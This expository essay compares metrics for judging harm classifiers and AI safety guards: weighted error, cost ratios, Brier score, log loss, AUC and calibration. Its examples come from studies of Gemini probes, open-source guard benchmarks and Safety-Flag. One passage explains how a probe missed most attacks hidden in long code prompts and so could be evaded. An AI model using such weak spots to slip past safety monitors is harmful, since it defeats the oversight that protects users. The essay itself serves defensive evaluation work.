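Google DeepMind used a weighted score of this kind to develop classifiers for Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares two kinds of classifier for detecting prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The first is a probe, a small model that takes as input the internal activations of the model it monitors. These activations are numbers that the monitored model computes anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra compute. The second is a full language model that classifies the prompt according to fixed instructions. The paper tests Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro in this role.

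The nine test sets fall into three groups:

- **Ordinary traffic (two sets):** short coding prompts, and coding prompts padded with whole code repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens.
- **Harmless security prompts (two sets):** single requests, such as one to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and synthetic conversations that resemble the build-up to an attack but never turn malicious.
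- **Attacks (five sets):** short requests, requests buried in long prompts, conversations that escalate over several turns, known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

The score is a weighted average of error rates:

weighted error = (5 × miss rate + 2 × false-alarm rate on security prompts + 50 × false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic) / 57

Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because real attacks are very rare. They wanted to almost never flag ordinary prompts but could accept occasionally flagging a harmless security question. They used the score to set the probes' thresholds on separate validation data and then to rank all the classifiers on the test sets.

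An earlier version of the work gave misses a weight of 1. The classifiers it favoured had few false alarms but missed a great many attacks, so Kramár and colleagues raised the weight to 5. They published the results under both sets of weights, and Flash and Pro change places:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, average of five sets | 11.51% | 18.96% |
| False-alarm rate, security prompts | 16.88% | 9.91% |
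| False-alarm rate, ordinary traffic | 0.495% | 0.225% |
| Weighted error, misses at 5 | **2.04%** | 2.21% |
| Weighted error, misses at 1 | 1.32% | **0.94%** |

The first three rows are plain averages of the error rates within each group, calculated from the published tables. Putting them into the formula (with 53 in place of 57 when misses count 1) reproduces all four published scores.

The order of the two models reverses only because the weights change. A prompted Gemini model answers yes or no and has no threshold to adjust, so each model's decisions and error rates are the same under both sets of weights. By the same arithmetic, the models tie at a miss weight of about 3.7, with Flash better above that and Pro better below it.

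The wider ranking also changes. Flash comes first of 16 classifiers when misses have a weight of 5, but eighth of 15 when they have a weight of 1, behind six probes and Pro. (The probes' decisions did change, because Kramár and colleagues chose new thresholds for them.) The study concludes that Flash is the better model to pair with a probe in a two-stage system, where the probe decides the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. Anyone who preferred the lower miss weight would need to recheck that conclusion, although Flash would still be cheaper to run.

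Chance could explain some of this. The false-alarm rates on long ordinary prompts, 0.74% for Flash and 0.25% for Pro, are consistent with about six false alarms for Flash and two for Pro among roughly 800 prompts. Because this group is weighted so heavily, four more false alarms from Flash would have put Pro ahead even with misses weighted at 5. Kramár and colleagues warn that their error bars are wide.

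### What a weight on a rate means for a single error

The weights of 5 and 50 apply to the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, not to individual errors, so they don't imply that blocking an ordinary coding question is ten times as bad as missing a cyberattack. If attacks are rare, one percentage point of the miss rate is a handful of requests, while one percentage point of the false-alarm rate is a very large number.

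In the formula for expected cost, the miss rate has a weight of πλ and the false-alarm rate has a weight of 1 − π. Setting the ratio of these equal to the ratio of the published weights gives the price of a single miss:

λ = (miss weight / false-alarm weight) × (1 − π)/π

Kramár and colleagues don't report how common attacks are in Gemini's traffic, so the shares below are only illustrative:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Price of a miss at 5:50 | Price of a miss at 1:50 |
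|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 false alarms | 2 false alarms |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 false alarms | 200 false alarms |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 false alarms | 20,000 false alarms |

If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, Flash and Pro would tie when one miss counted as much as about 740 false alarms. A security team can at least discuss whether a miss is that much worse than a false alarm, whereas it is much harder to have an opinion about whether the miss weight should be 3 or 4.

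The weight of 2 on security prompts also relies on an unstated assumption about how common they are. If they made up 1% of harmless prompts, a weight of 2 for that 1% and 50 for the other 99% would make a false alarm on a security prompt about four times as bad as one on an ordinary prompt. Kramár and colleagues say they want the opposite. Their weights match that aim only if security prompts make up more than about 4% of harmless prompts.

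The averages within each group raise the same issue. Prompts of around 900,000 tokens get half the weight on ordinary traffic, though they are probably a small part of what people send. If nearly all ordinary prompts were short, the false-alarm rates would be 0.25% for Flash and 0.20% for Pro, and the miss weight at which the two tie would fall from 3.7 to 2.2.

An evaluator can avoid these problems by stating the weight of each error and the expected share of each kind of traffic separately, then multiplying them. Finding those numbers is a separate problem. If nobody can agree on a single set of weights, the evaluator can score the classifier over many weight ratios instead.

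### When a low total hides a failure

A basic attention probe (one that learns which tokens to give more weight) missed 92% of the attacks in long prompts. When misses had a weight of 1, it still ranked third of the 15 classifiers, with a weighted error of 0.94%, level with Pro. An attacker who learned to hide a request in a large block of code would have got past the probe more than nine times in ten.

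The formula makes this almost inevitable. Long attacks are one of five attack sets, so missing every one of them adds only 0.38 percentage points to the score. A probe that rarely flags long prompts also raises few false alarms on them, and this one raised none. Flagging nothing would score just 1.89%, and five of the 15 classifiers did worse than that. Ferrer's normalisation would have exposed the problem by showing that a weighted error of 0.94%, which sounds excellent, is half what a classifier would score by flagging nothing.

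Giving misses more weight helps, but not enough. With misses weighted at 5, the same kind of probe missed 88% of the long attacks and ranked ninth of 16. The deeper problem is that attackers look for the method that works, so they won't keep using each method in the fixed proportions that an average over attack sets assumes.

Critics of single scores made a similar complaint during the tornado dispute. Murphy reports that the meteorologist Köppen thought expressing a forecast's worth in one faultless number was almost as impossible as putting a number on a person or a nation. Köppen wanted full tables of forecasts and outcomes.

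Defenders of weighting errors can accept much of this and limit the error rate on every slice of the data before comparing weighted errors. If no attack set could have a miss rate above 50%, the attention probe would be excluded, and Pro would have the lowest weighted error when misses have a weight of 1. With a limit of 25%, only Flash would remain. Some probes might meet these limits with lower thresholds, since Kramár and colleagues didn't choose the thresholds to meet them.

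Like the limits on false alarms described earlier, slice limits can disqualify a classifier over a tiny change. Kramár and colleagues sometimes used a metric with hard cutoffs on false-alarm rates but found its sudden jumps too confusing.

A smoother remedy is to score classifiers on the worst attack set instead of the average, on the assumption that attackers will find the weak spot. Recalculating this way from the published rates, with each miss still weighted at 1, puts Pro first and moves the attention probe from third to eighth.

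Anyone can do this recalculation because Kramár and colleagues published all nine error rates beside each total. Ferrer and colleagues likewise advise reporting results for meaningful subsets of the data as well as the overall cost, which lets readers who care about long prompts see the 92%.

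## The case for averaging over a range of costs

When Google DeepMind raised its weight on misses from 1 to 5, two of the classifiers it was comparing swapped places in the ranking. A developer who releases a guard for anyone to download has a harder problem, because each user weighs misses against false alarms differently. A homework helper might treat a miss as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, while a service that answers chemistry questions might treat it as 1,000 times as bad. Even a single operator usually has only a rough idea of this ratio when choosing a classifier.

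Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, argue that the metric should then average the loss over all the cost ratios that are plausible. Their framework sorts decisions by whether each item can be decided on its own or the number of flags is fixed, and by whether the threshold is known when someone picks the classifier:

| | Each item decided on its own | Fixed number of flags |
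|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | Expected cost or net benefit (accuracy if λ = 1) | Precision or recall among the top K items |
| Threshold uncertain | Brier score or log loss | AUC, or the area under the precision-recall curve |

A guard that blocks messages belongs in the left column, because blocking one message doesn't stop it from blocking another. A team that can review exactly 200 messages a day has a fixed number of places, so it belongs in the right column. The best classifier for that team is the one with the most harmful messages in its top 200, whatever the cost ratio, because replacing a harmless message on the list with a harmful one removes both a false alarm and a miss.

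Flores and colleagues think the most common case in practice is independent decisions with an uncertain threshold, but researchers seldom use the metrics that suit it, such as the Brier score and log loss. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with a yes-or-no classifier, 56% at ICML (general machine learning) and 61% at FAccT (fairness and accountability) reported accuracy, and 79% at CHIL (health) reported AUC. Fewer than 15% reported a Brier score or log loss. The team checked only a few papers by hand, so the percentages are approximate.

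### How the Brier score and log loss average costs

Flores and colleagues write the cost of a false alarm as c and the cost of a miss as 1 − c, so the two always add up to 1. In terms of the cost ratio, c = 1/(1 + λ), which is also the best threshold for calibrated scores. The loss is

loss(c) = c × (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + (1 − c) × π × miss rate

This is the expected cost divided by 1 + λ. Accuracy is the special case in which the two errors cost the same:

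accuracy = 1 − 2 × loss(1/2)

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a classifier's score s and the truth y, which is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. It looks unrelated to costs, but suppose that many operators use the same classifier, with values of c spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that each uses c as the threshold. A harmful message with score s gets past every operator whose c is above s, and each of them loses 1 − c. Adding up these losses gives (1 − s)²/2. A harmless message is flagged by every operator whose c is below s, which adds up to s²/2. Doubling these totals gives the squared difference, so

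Brier score = average of (y − s)² = 2 × average of loss(c), with c uniform from 0 to 1

(Flores and colleagues leave out the 2 when they state this theorem, but their proof includes it.)

Log loss is the average of −ln(the probability given to the truth). It adds up the same losses with more weight on extreme values of c:

log loss = ∫ loss(c) / (c(1 − c)) dc, for c from 0 to 1

The Brier score and log loss imply very different assumptions about how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. The Brier score gives half its weight to cost ratios below 1, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only 8% to ratios between 10 and 100. Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, so the range from 10 to 100 counts as much as the range from 1 to 10 or from 100 to 1,000.

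A Brier score also needs a baseline. Giving every message a score equal to the prevalence, π, gives a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.065 when 7% of messages are harmful and 0.246 when 44% are. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, therefore advises comparing Brier scores only within the same population. Hoessly also warns that a low score doesn't prove that a model is calibrated.

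### Averaging only over plausible ratios

Flores and colleagues' main proposal is to average over a stated interval of c, from a to b. The calculation starts by clipping each score to the interval, so that scores below a become a and scores above b become b. Clipping removes differences that wouldn't change any plausible operator's decision. The bounded Brier score averages evenly over c:

average loss = [average of (y − clip(s))² − average of (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a))

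The bounded log loss averages evenly over the logarithm of λ:

average loss = [log loss of clip(s) − log loss of clip(y)] / (ln λ_max − ln λ_min)

Suppose two classifiers, J and K, score 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. The scores are calibrated, apart from rounding:

| Score | J: harmful / harmless | K: harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 54 / 6 | |
| 0.5 | | 50 / 50 |
| 0.08 | | 40 / 460 |
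| 0.005 | 46 / 9,894 | |
| 0.001 | | 10 / 9,390 |

If λ is between 10 and 100, c is between 1/101 (0.0099) and 1/11 (0.0909). J's scores of 0.9 and K's scores of 0.5 both become 0.0909, because every operator in the range would flag those messages. Scores of 0.005 and 0.001 both become 0.0099, and K's 0.08 doesn't change.

Each harmful message with a clipped score of 0.0099 then adds 0.9901² − 0.9091² = 0.154 to the total for the bounded Brier score. Each harmless message with a clipped score of 0.0909 adds 0.0909² − 0.0099² = 0.0082. Over all the messages, J's total is 7.13 and K's is 5.64. Dividing by 10,000 × 2 × 0.081 gives the average loss:

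| Metric | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **99.5%** | 99.0% |
| Brier score | **0.0051** | 0.0072 |
| Log loss | 0.031 | **0.029** |
| Bounded Brier score, λ from 10 to 100 | 0.0044 | **0.0035** |
| Bounded log loss, λ from 10 to 100 | 0.0045 | **0.0028** |

J does better on the ordinary Brier score, but K does better on both bounded scores. J makes fewer errors in total, but when the threshold is below 8%, K misses 10 harmful messages and J misses 46. K has the lower cost whenever λ is above 14, which is most of the range.

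Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal with real data on breast cancer. Doctors disagree about how high a patient's risk should be before they prescribe the preventive drug tamoxifen. Suggested thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%, or λ from about 59 down to 32. They trained one model to focus on a threshold of 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was the worst of four models, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but its bounded log loss was the best, 0.0123 against 0.0153. It still had the best bounded log loss when they changed the interval slightly.

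An interval is also easier to defend than a single number or a detailed probability distribution over costs. A safety team that couldn't agree on λ = 30 might well agree that λ is between 10 and 100.

### Decision curves and the dispute over the Brier score

Medical researchers use a related method called decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It is based on net benefit, which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* defines as recall × prevalence minus a weighted false-alarm term. With λ as the cost ratio, the formula becomes

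net benefit = π × recall − (1 − π) × false-alarm rate / λ = π − expected cost / λ

This is Peirce's profit formula for tornado warnings, with the gain from a correct warning set to 1 and the loss from a false one set to 1/λ. At λ = 100, K's net benefit is 0.0085, equivalent to catching 85 of the 100 harmful messages with no false alarms, while J's is equivalent to catching 54. At λ = 10, J has the higher net benefit, equivalent to catching 53 messages compared with 45 for K.

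A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) say a major advantage of the method is that it needs no outside data on costs and preferences. Someone still has to choose the range. For a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, clinicians from several countries settled on thresholds from 5% to 40% for advanced surgery, which correspond to λ from 19 down to 1.5 (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*).

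Van Calster and colleagues checked whether each of 32 metrics gives the best expected score to the true probabilities, and whether it either leaves costs out or includes them properly. F1 was the only one that failed both tests. In medicine, they recommend reporting AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the scores for each outcome, and net benefit with a decision curve. Ferrer prefers normalised expected cost because it has a fixed baseline, which net benefit lacks.

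*Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, gives an example where a doctor can't choose between two prostate cancer models using the older metrics. One model had a higher AUC than the other, 0.67 to 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated. Net benefit reflects both ranking and calibration at the threshold where the doctor would act.

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, compared the two approaches in four common clinical scenarios and found that the Brier score gave inappropriate results in each. Flores and colleagues recreated the data with a million simulated patients, a fifth of whom had the disease:

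| Test | Brier score | Net benefit at a 5% threshold | Bounded Brier score, 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 0.41 | **0.17** | **0.12** |
| Highly specific | **0.14** | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Assume everyone is ill | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Assume no one is ill | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The Brier score ranks the highly sensitive test below assuming that no one is ill, which is absurd if missing the disease is much worse than a false alarm. The bounded Brier score and net benefit both rank the test first. They still give different results for assuming that everyone is ill, which does well at a 5% threshold but has no net benefit at 20%.

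This largely answers Assel and colleagues' objection, because the problem came from averaging over thresholds that no doctor would use. Decision curves are still useful because they show that the better of J and K changes at λ = 14, which an average hides.

### What AUC assumes about costs

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so AUC seems to require no choice of threshold or cost ratio.

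Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, shows that AUC does contain cost weights and that they differ from one classifier to the next. For calibrated scores,

AUC = 1 − (average of loss(c), with c drawn from the classifier's own scores) / (2π(1 − π))

J gives 99.4% of messages a score of about 0.005, so its AUC depends almost entirely on its loss at a λ of around 200. K gives 94% of messages a score of about 0.001, so most of the weight in its AUC is at a λ of around 1,000. Values of λ between 10 and 100 get no weight for J and 5% of the weight for K. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. The weight that F1 gives a miss also changes with the classifier, as described earlier.

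Hand's replacement, the H measure, uses the same distribution of c for every classifier. The default is centred on equal costs and gives cost ratios between 10 and 100 only about 2% of the weight, which makes it a poor choice for serious harms. Hand also suggests a lopsided version for problems where one error is worse, but its weight peaks at λ = 3. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later revised the default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012).

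Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, dispute the claim that AUC is incoherent and offer another way to read it as an average over thresholds and costs. Van Calster and colleagues also defend AUC, but only as a measure of how well scores separate the two classes. If that is all it measures, even a perfect AUC doesn't establish that a model is useful. For example, dividing every score by 100 leaves AUC unchanged, but an operator with a fixed threshold might then flag nothing.

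AUC fits better when the number of flags is limited but unknown. Hand notes that if a team is equally likely to select any share of items from 0% to 100%, average recall is π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC. But few review teams are that uncertain. J's AUC is 0.77 and K's is 0.93, yet a team that could review only 60 of the 10,000 messages would find 54 harmful ones with J and about 30 with K. If it could review 600, it would find about 57 with J and 90 with K.

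Many researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when harmful items are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers that called it better for rare classes, 167 of them without a citation. They prove that it actually differs from AUC in how it weights ranking errors. If a harmful item ranks just below a harmless one, swapping the two raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more near the top.

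That emphasis makes sense when false alarms have a high cost. When misses have a high cost, the threshold will be low, and the errors that matter are harmful items with scores near the bottom. J's precision-recall area is 0.49 and K's is 0.31 by the usual stepwise calculation, so J ranks higher on this metric even though it has the higher cost at nearly every cost ratio from 10 to 100. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC over the precision-recall area for such cases.

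They also show that the precision-recall area can favour groups in which positives are more common. In a simulation with two groups, 5% of the first and 1% of the second were positive. Selecting random changes to the scores to increase this area improved the ranking in the first group but worsened it in the second. On four real datasets, results were mixed when the groups had similar rates of positives, and the bias grew as the rates moved apart. A developer who tuned a guard this way across several languages might therefore neglect those in which harmful messages are rarest.

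### Guards that return only a verdict

Averaging over costs is most useful when each operator can adjust the threshold. But many guards return only "safe" or "unsafe", so every operator gets the same error rates. The loss of such a guard is linear in the cost ratio c, so its average over any range of c equals the loss at a single value of c.

That ratio depends on how the average is taken. Guard G from the earlier example has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and guard H has 70% and 1%. If 1% of messages are harmful, their break-even ratio is 19.8. Three reasonable ways to average over λ from 10 to 100 don't all pick the same guard:

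| Method | Equivalent single ratio | Better guard |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded Brier score (even over c) | 18.8 | H |
| Bounded log loss (even over the logarithm of λ) | 26.0 | G |
| Expected cost in false alarms (even over λ) | 55 | G |

So agreeing on an interval doesn't always settle the choice. For someone unsure of the order of magnitude, the bounded log loss seems the most natural average, because it weights the range from 10 to 32 the same as the range from 32 to 100. But for comparing two guards that output only verdicts, the break-even ratio is more informative than any of these averages.

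The same problem affects an operator who has to fix one threshold before learning the cost ratio. Using the Brier score or log loss assumes that each operator will know the ratio when setting the threshold. That is reasonable for a downloadable guard with many users who know their ratios, but less so for a company that will never know its ratio precisely.

### Guards with overconfident scores

When a guard does return scores, the bounded metrics treat them as probabilities. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on nine guards and 12 public datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They took each guard's values for answers such as "safe" and "unsafe" and rescaled them to add up to 1. They then grouped the predictions by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between each group's average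 confidence and its share of correct predictions.

None of the guards did well. WildGuard had the lowest average error on prompts, 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, 11.4%. The first version of Llama Guard averaged 28.5% on prompts, ranging from 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation data to 68.1% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. WildGuard and the first and third versions of Llama Guard made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%.

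A good F1 score didn't guarantee good calibration. On prompts that used jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. Some scores also depended on the user's prompt rather than the answer being judged. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to judge a blank answer, it rated the answer 63% likely to be safe on average if the prompt was safe, but only 16% if the prompt was unsafe.

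Calibration error doesn't directly show whether a guard's scores are reliable near the thresholds that an operator with a high λ uses. For λ from 10 to 100, those thresholds are between about 1% and 9%. The guard calls a message with a score in that range safe with 91% to 99% confidence. If the test uses ten equally wide confidence groups, all of these messages fall into the top group, so the calibration error can't show whether messages scored at 1% are harmful less often than messages scored at 9%.

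One common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides each score's log-odds by a constant. This doesn't change the ranking or any decision at a threshold of 0.5, but it can greatly change decisions at low thresholds. With a constant of 2, a score of 0.001 becomes 0.031. An operator would flag the original score only if λ were above 999, but the new one if λ were above about 32.

Liu and colleagues used XSTest to choose the constant for each guard, then applied it to the other datasets. This helped most guards slightly on answers, lowering the average error of one HarmBench classifier from 17.8% to 14.6%, but it raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Another method, contextual calibration, corrects for the guard's bias on a blank input and needs no labelled data. It slightly improved most guards on prompts but raised WildGuard's error from 14.4% to 24.1%.

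Flores and colleagues suggest measuring how much of a guard's log loss comes from poor calibration by recalibrating its scores on the test data, without changing their order, and computing the loss again. The drop is the part due to calibration, and most of the rest is due to poor separation of harmful and harmless messages. In the breast-cancer study, one model had a lower AUC than a simpler model (0.574 versus 0.601) but a slightly better log loss, because it was much better calibrated. An operator with labelled examples from real traffic can recalibrate a guard that ranks messages well, but a guard that ranks them badly needs retraining or replacing.

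## Do rankings reverse when only the metric changes?

Real harm classifiers often swap ranks when only the metric changes, as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when the weight on misses rose from 1 to 5. But some pairs keep the same order however misses are weighted against false positives, and many apparent reversals have other causes, such as chance, a different threshold or different test data.

### When costs can't change the order

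One classifier dominates another if it has both a lower miss rate and a lower false-alarm rate. Its expected cost is then lower at every cost ratio and every prevalence, because both terms of the formula are smaller. Its accuracy, precision and F1 are also higher on any given test set.

A classifier that has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than another is better at deciding whether to flag or pass a message, but it can still score lower on a metric that measures more than that decision. In the first example with 1,000 messages, classifier C had fewer misses and fewer false alarms than B, yet B had the higher exact match.

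When neither classifier dominates, one has the higher recall and the other has fewer false alarms. If r₁ and r₂ are their recalls and f₁ and f₂ their false-alarm rates, their expected costs are equal when

(1 − π)f₁ + πλ(1 − r₁) = (1 − π)f₂ + πλ(1 − r₂)

Solving for λ gives the break-even ratio:

λ* = (1 − π)/π × (f₁ − f₂)/(r₁ − r₂)

The classifier with the higher recall has the lower expected cost only above this ratio. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* shows the same condition on a graph of recall against the false-alarm rate, where classifiers with equal expected cost lie on a straight line.

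The two trivial rules also have a place on this graph. Flagging nothing has a recall and a false-alarm rate of zero, and flagging everything has 100% for both. Putting them into the formula shows that a classifier with recall r and false-alarm rate f is cheaper than both rules only when

(1 − π)/π × f/r < λ < (1 − π)/π × (1 − f)/(1 − r)

Guard G from the earlier example has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. If 1% of messages are harmful, the guard is worth using when a miss is between 5.5 and about 940 times as bad as a false alarm.

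### Fourteen guards, one set of verdicts

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guards on 79,331 texts, 54.7% of them unsafe. They rank the guards by recall because they consider missing harmful content riskier than flagging safe content. They also report precision, F1 and accuracy, and the false-alarm rates follow from recall and precision. These are seven of the guards, with flagging everything for comparison:

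| Guard | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | **84.0%** | 68.8% | 0.756 | 70.4% | 46.0% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 74.9% | **0.761** | **73.4%** | 31.2% |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 76.8% | 0.726 | 71.6% | 25.1% |
| DynaGuard | 66.6% | 77.2% | 0.715 | 71.0% | 23.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | **82.2%** | 0.586 | 64.8% | 11.9% |
| Llama Guard | 33.3% | 78.5% | 0.468 | 58.6% | 11.0% |
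| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24.9% | 80.7% | 0.380 | 55.6% | **7.2%** |
| Flag everything | 100% | 54.7% | 0.707 | 54.7% | 100% |

Four different guards win at least one column, although every column comes from the same verdicts on the same texts. Qwen Guard wins on recall, Nemotron on F1 and accuracy, ShieldGemma on precision, and GPT-OSS Safeguard on the false-alarm rate. (The paper's confusion matrices differ from its main results for several guards. They give Nemotron a false-alarm rate of 39%, at which Qwen Guard would win on F1 and accuracy too. The main results are consistent with one another, so they are probably the right ones.)

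Flagging everything has a higher F1 than eight of the 14 guards. It is also hard to beat on weighted error, which counts misses and false alarms according to how bad each is, because more than half the texts in this test set are unsafe. Qwen Guard has a lower weighted error than Nemotron only if a miss is more than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is more than 2.8 times as bad, flagging everything has a lower weighted error than Qwen Guard. So on this data, treating misses as much worse than false alarms favours blocking every message over using Qwen Guard.

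### Weighting each kind of harm equally

Harsh and colleagues also give each guard's recall for eight kinds of harm. Three guards come out in opposite orders on pooled recall and on the macro average of these eight figures:

| Guard | Pooled recall | Average over eight kinds of harm | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthicalEye | **60%** | 54% | 36% |
| PoliteGuard | 59% | 56% | 54% |
| GuardReasoner | 51% | **58%** | 22% |

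EthicalEye catches about 90% of harassment, the largest category, but only 19% of violence and 22% of health misinformation. GuardReasoner catches 88% of violence but only 29% of harassment.

Parts of this reversal are fragile. Only 173 texts concern suicide or self-harm, and without that category PoliteGuard's lead over EthicalEye on the average shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.5. An appendix to the paper lists GuardReasoner's pooled recall as 61% instead of 51%, which would put it first of the three on both measures. PoliteGuard would be a poor choice on either measure, since it flags 59% of unsafe texts and 54% of safe ones.

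The category results also show that a guard that dominates overall can still be the worse choice. Nemotron dominates WildGuard overall, with 77% recall against 74% and a false-alarm rate of 31% against 33%. But WildGuard misses fewer of the suicide and self-harm texts (4.0% against 6.9%) and less of the hate speech (19% against 29%). If an operator gives misses of those two harms enough weight, WildGuard has the lower weighted error. Dominance guarantees a lower weighted error only when every miss has the same weight, or when the dominant guard also misses less of each kind of harm.

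### The cheapest guard when harm is rare

Most products see far less harm than this test set contains. Suppose that 1% of messages are harmful and that the guards keep the same error rates. The cheapest choice then depends on the cost ratio as follows (Harsh and colleagues don't report these ranges, which are arithmetic from their recall and precision figures):

| Cost ratio λ | Cheapest choice at 1% prevalence |
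|---|---|
| Below 26 | Flag nothing |
| 26 to 56 | ShieldGemma |
| 56 to 59 | DynaGuard |
| 59 to 71 | Granite Guardian |
| 71 to 218 | Nemotron |
| 218 to 333 | Qwen Guard |
| Above 333 | Flag everything |

At λ = 100, the expected cost per message is 0.54 for Nemotron, 0.62 for Qwen Guard and 0.66 for ShieldGemma, compared with 1.00 for flagging nothing and 0.99 for flagging everything. If only 0.1% of messages were harmful, each boundary would be about ten times as high, and flagging nothing would have the lowest expected cost up to about λ = 260.

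Nine of the 14 guards never appear in the table. Other guards dominate six of them. A mixture of two other options dominates each of the remaining three, GPT-OSS Safeguard, Llama Guard and GuardReasoner, though no single guard does. Provost and Fawcett show that an operator can reach any point on the line between two classifiers by choosing between them at random for each message. For instance, an operator could send a random 93% of messages to ShieldGemma and pass the rest unchecked. This would match Llama Guard's 11% false-alarm rate but catch 42% of the unsafe texts instead of 33%.

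GPT-OSS Safeguard, which raises the fewest false alarms, would have the lowest weighted error of the 14 guards at ratios below about 23. Flagging nothing has an even lower weighted error at those ratios, so GPT-OSS Safeguard is never the best choice on this data.

These boundaries depend heavily on the source of the safe texts. All of them come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring prompts with automatic toxicity scores. Harsh and colleagues counted a text as safe if it scored 0.5 or lower, and 79% of the safe texts scored above 0.3. Ordinary questions to a chatbot would probably cause far fewer false alarms.

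Results at other cut-offs give some idea of the difference. On texts with scores of 0.3 or lower, Nemotron's false-alarm rate works out at about 9% instead of 31%, and Qwen Guard's at 25% instead of 46%. With these rates and the same miss rates, flagging nothing would be the best option only up to a ratio of about 8, and Nemotron would be best from about 16 to 230. Nemotron's lead in the middle of the range therefore seems fairly robust, but a buyer shouldn't rely on the exact boundaries.

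### Safety-Flag and its map of costs

Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, took about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and had general-purpose language models flag or pass each one:

| Model | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | **86.4%** |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | **7.5%** | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 79.5% |
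| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | **9.8%** | 54.1% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 53.6% |

Llama and OLMo make opposite errors. Llama flagged a sentence about the relief of coming out to one's parents, while OLMo failed to flag a claim that disabled children don't belong in public schools.

Two versions of F1 also rank these two models in opposite orders. Hu's main score, which averages the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for harmless items, is 0.64 for OLMo and 0.44 for Llama. The ordinary F1, for harmful items alone, works out to about 0.59 for OLMo and 0.67 for Llama. A classifier that flagged every item would also score 0.67.

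Hu then uses the expected-cost formula to map which of the six models is cheapest for 15 combinations of prevalence and cost ratio. The map leaves out the trivial rules. Adding them changes six of its cells, which have an arrow here:

| Cost ratio λ | 1% harmful | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OLMo → flag nothing | OLMo → flag nothing | OLMo → flag nothing | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
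| 5 | OLMo → flag nothing | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| 10 | OLMo → flag nothing | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma → flag everything |

When 1% of messages are harmful, flagging nothing has a lower expected cost than any of the six models at all three cost ratios. OLMo, which Hu concludes is the preferred model when harm is rare, has expected costs of 0.102, 0.124 and 0.151 per message, compared with 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 for flagging nothing. None of the six is worth using until a miss is about 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

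OLMo is never the best choice at any prevalence or cost ratio if flagging nothing is also an option. An operator who ran Qwen2.5-32B on 53% of messages and passed the rest unchecked would catch 48% of harmful items, compared with 46% for OLMo, with the same number of false alarms. Gemma, by contrast, would be the best choice at 50% prevalence for cost ratios between about 7.2 and 9.7, which fall between two rows of the map.

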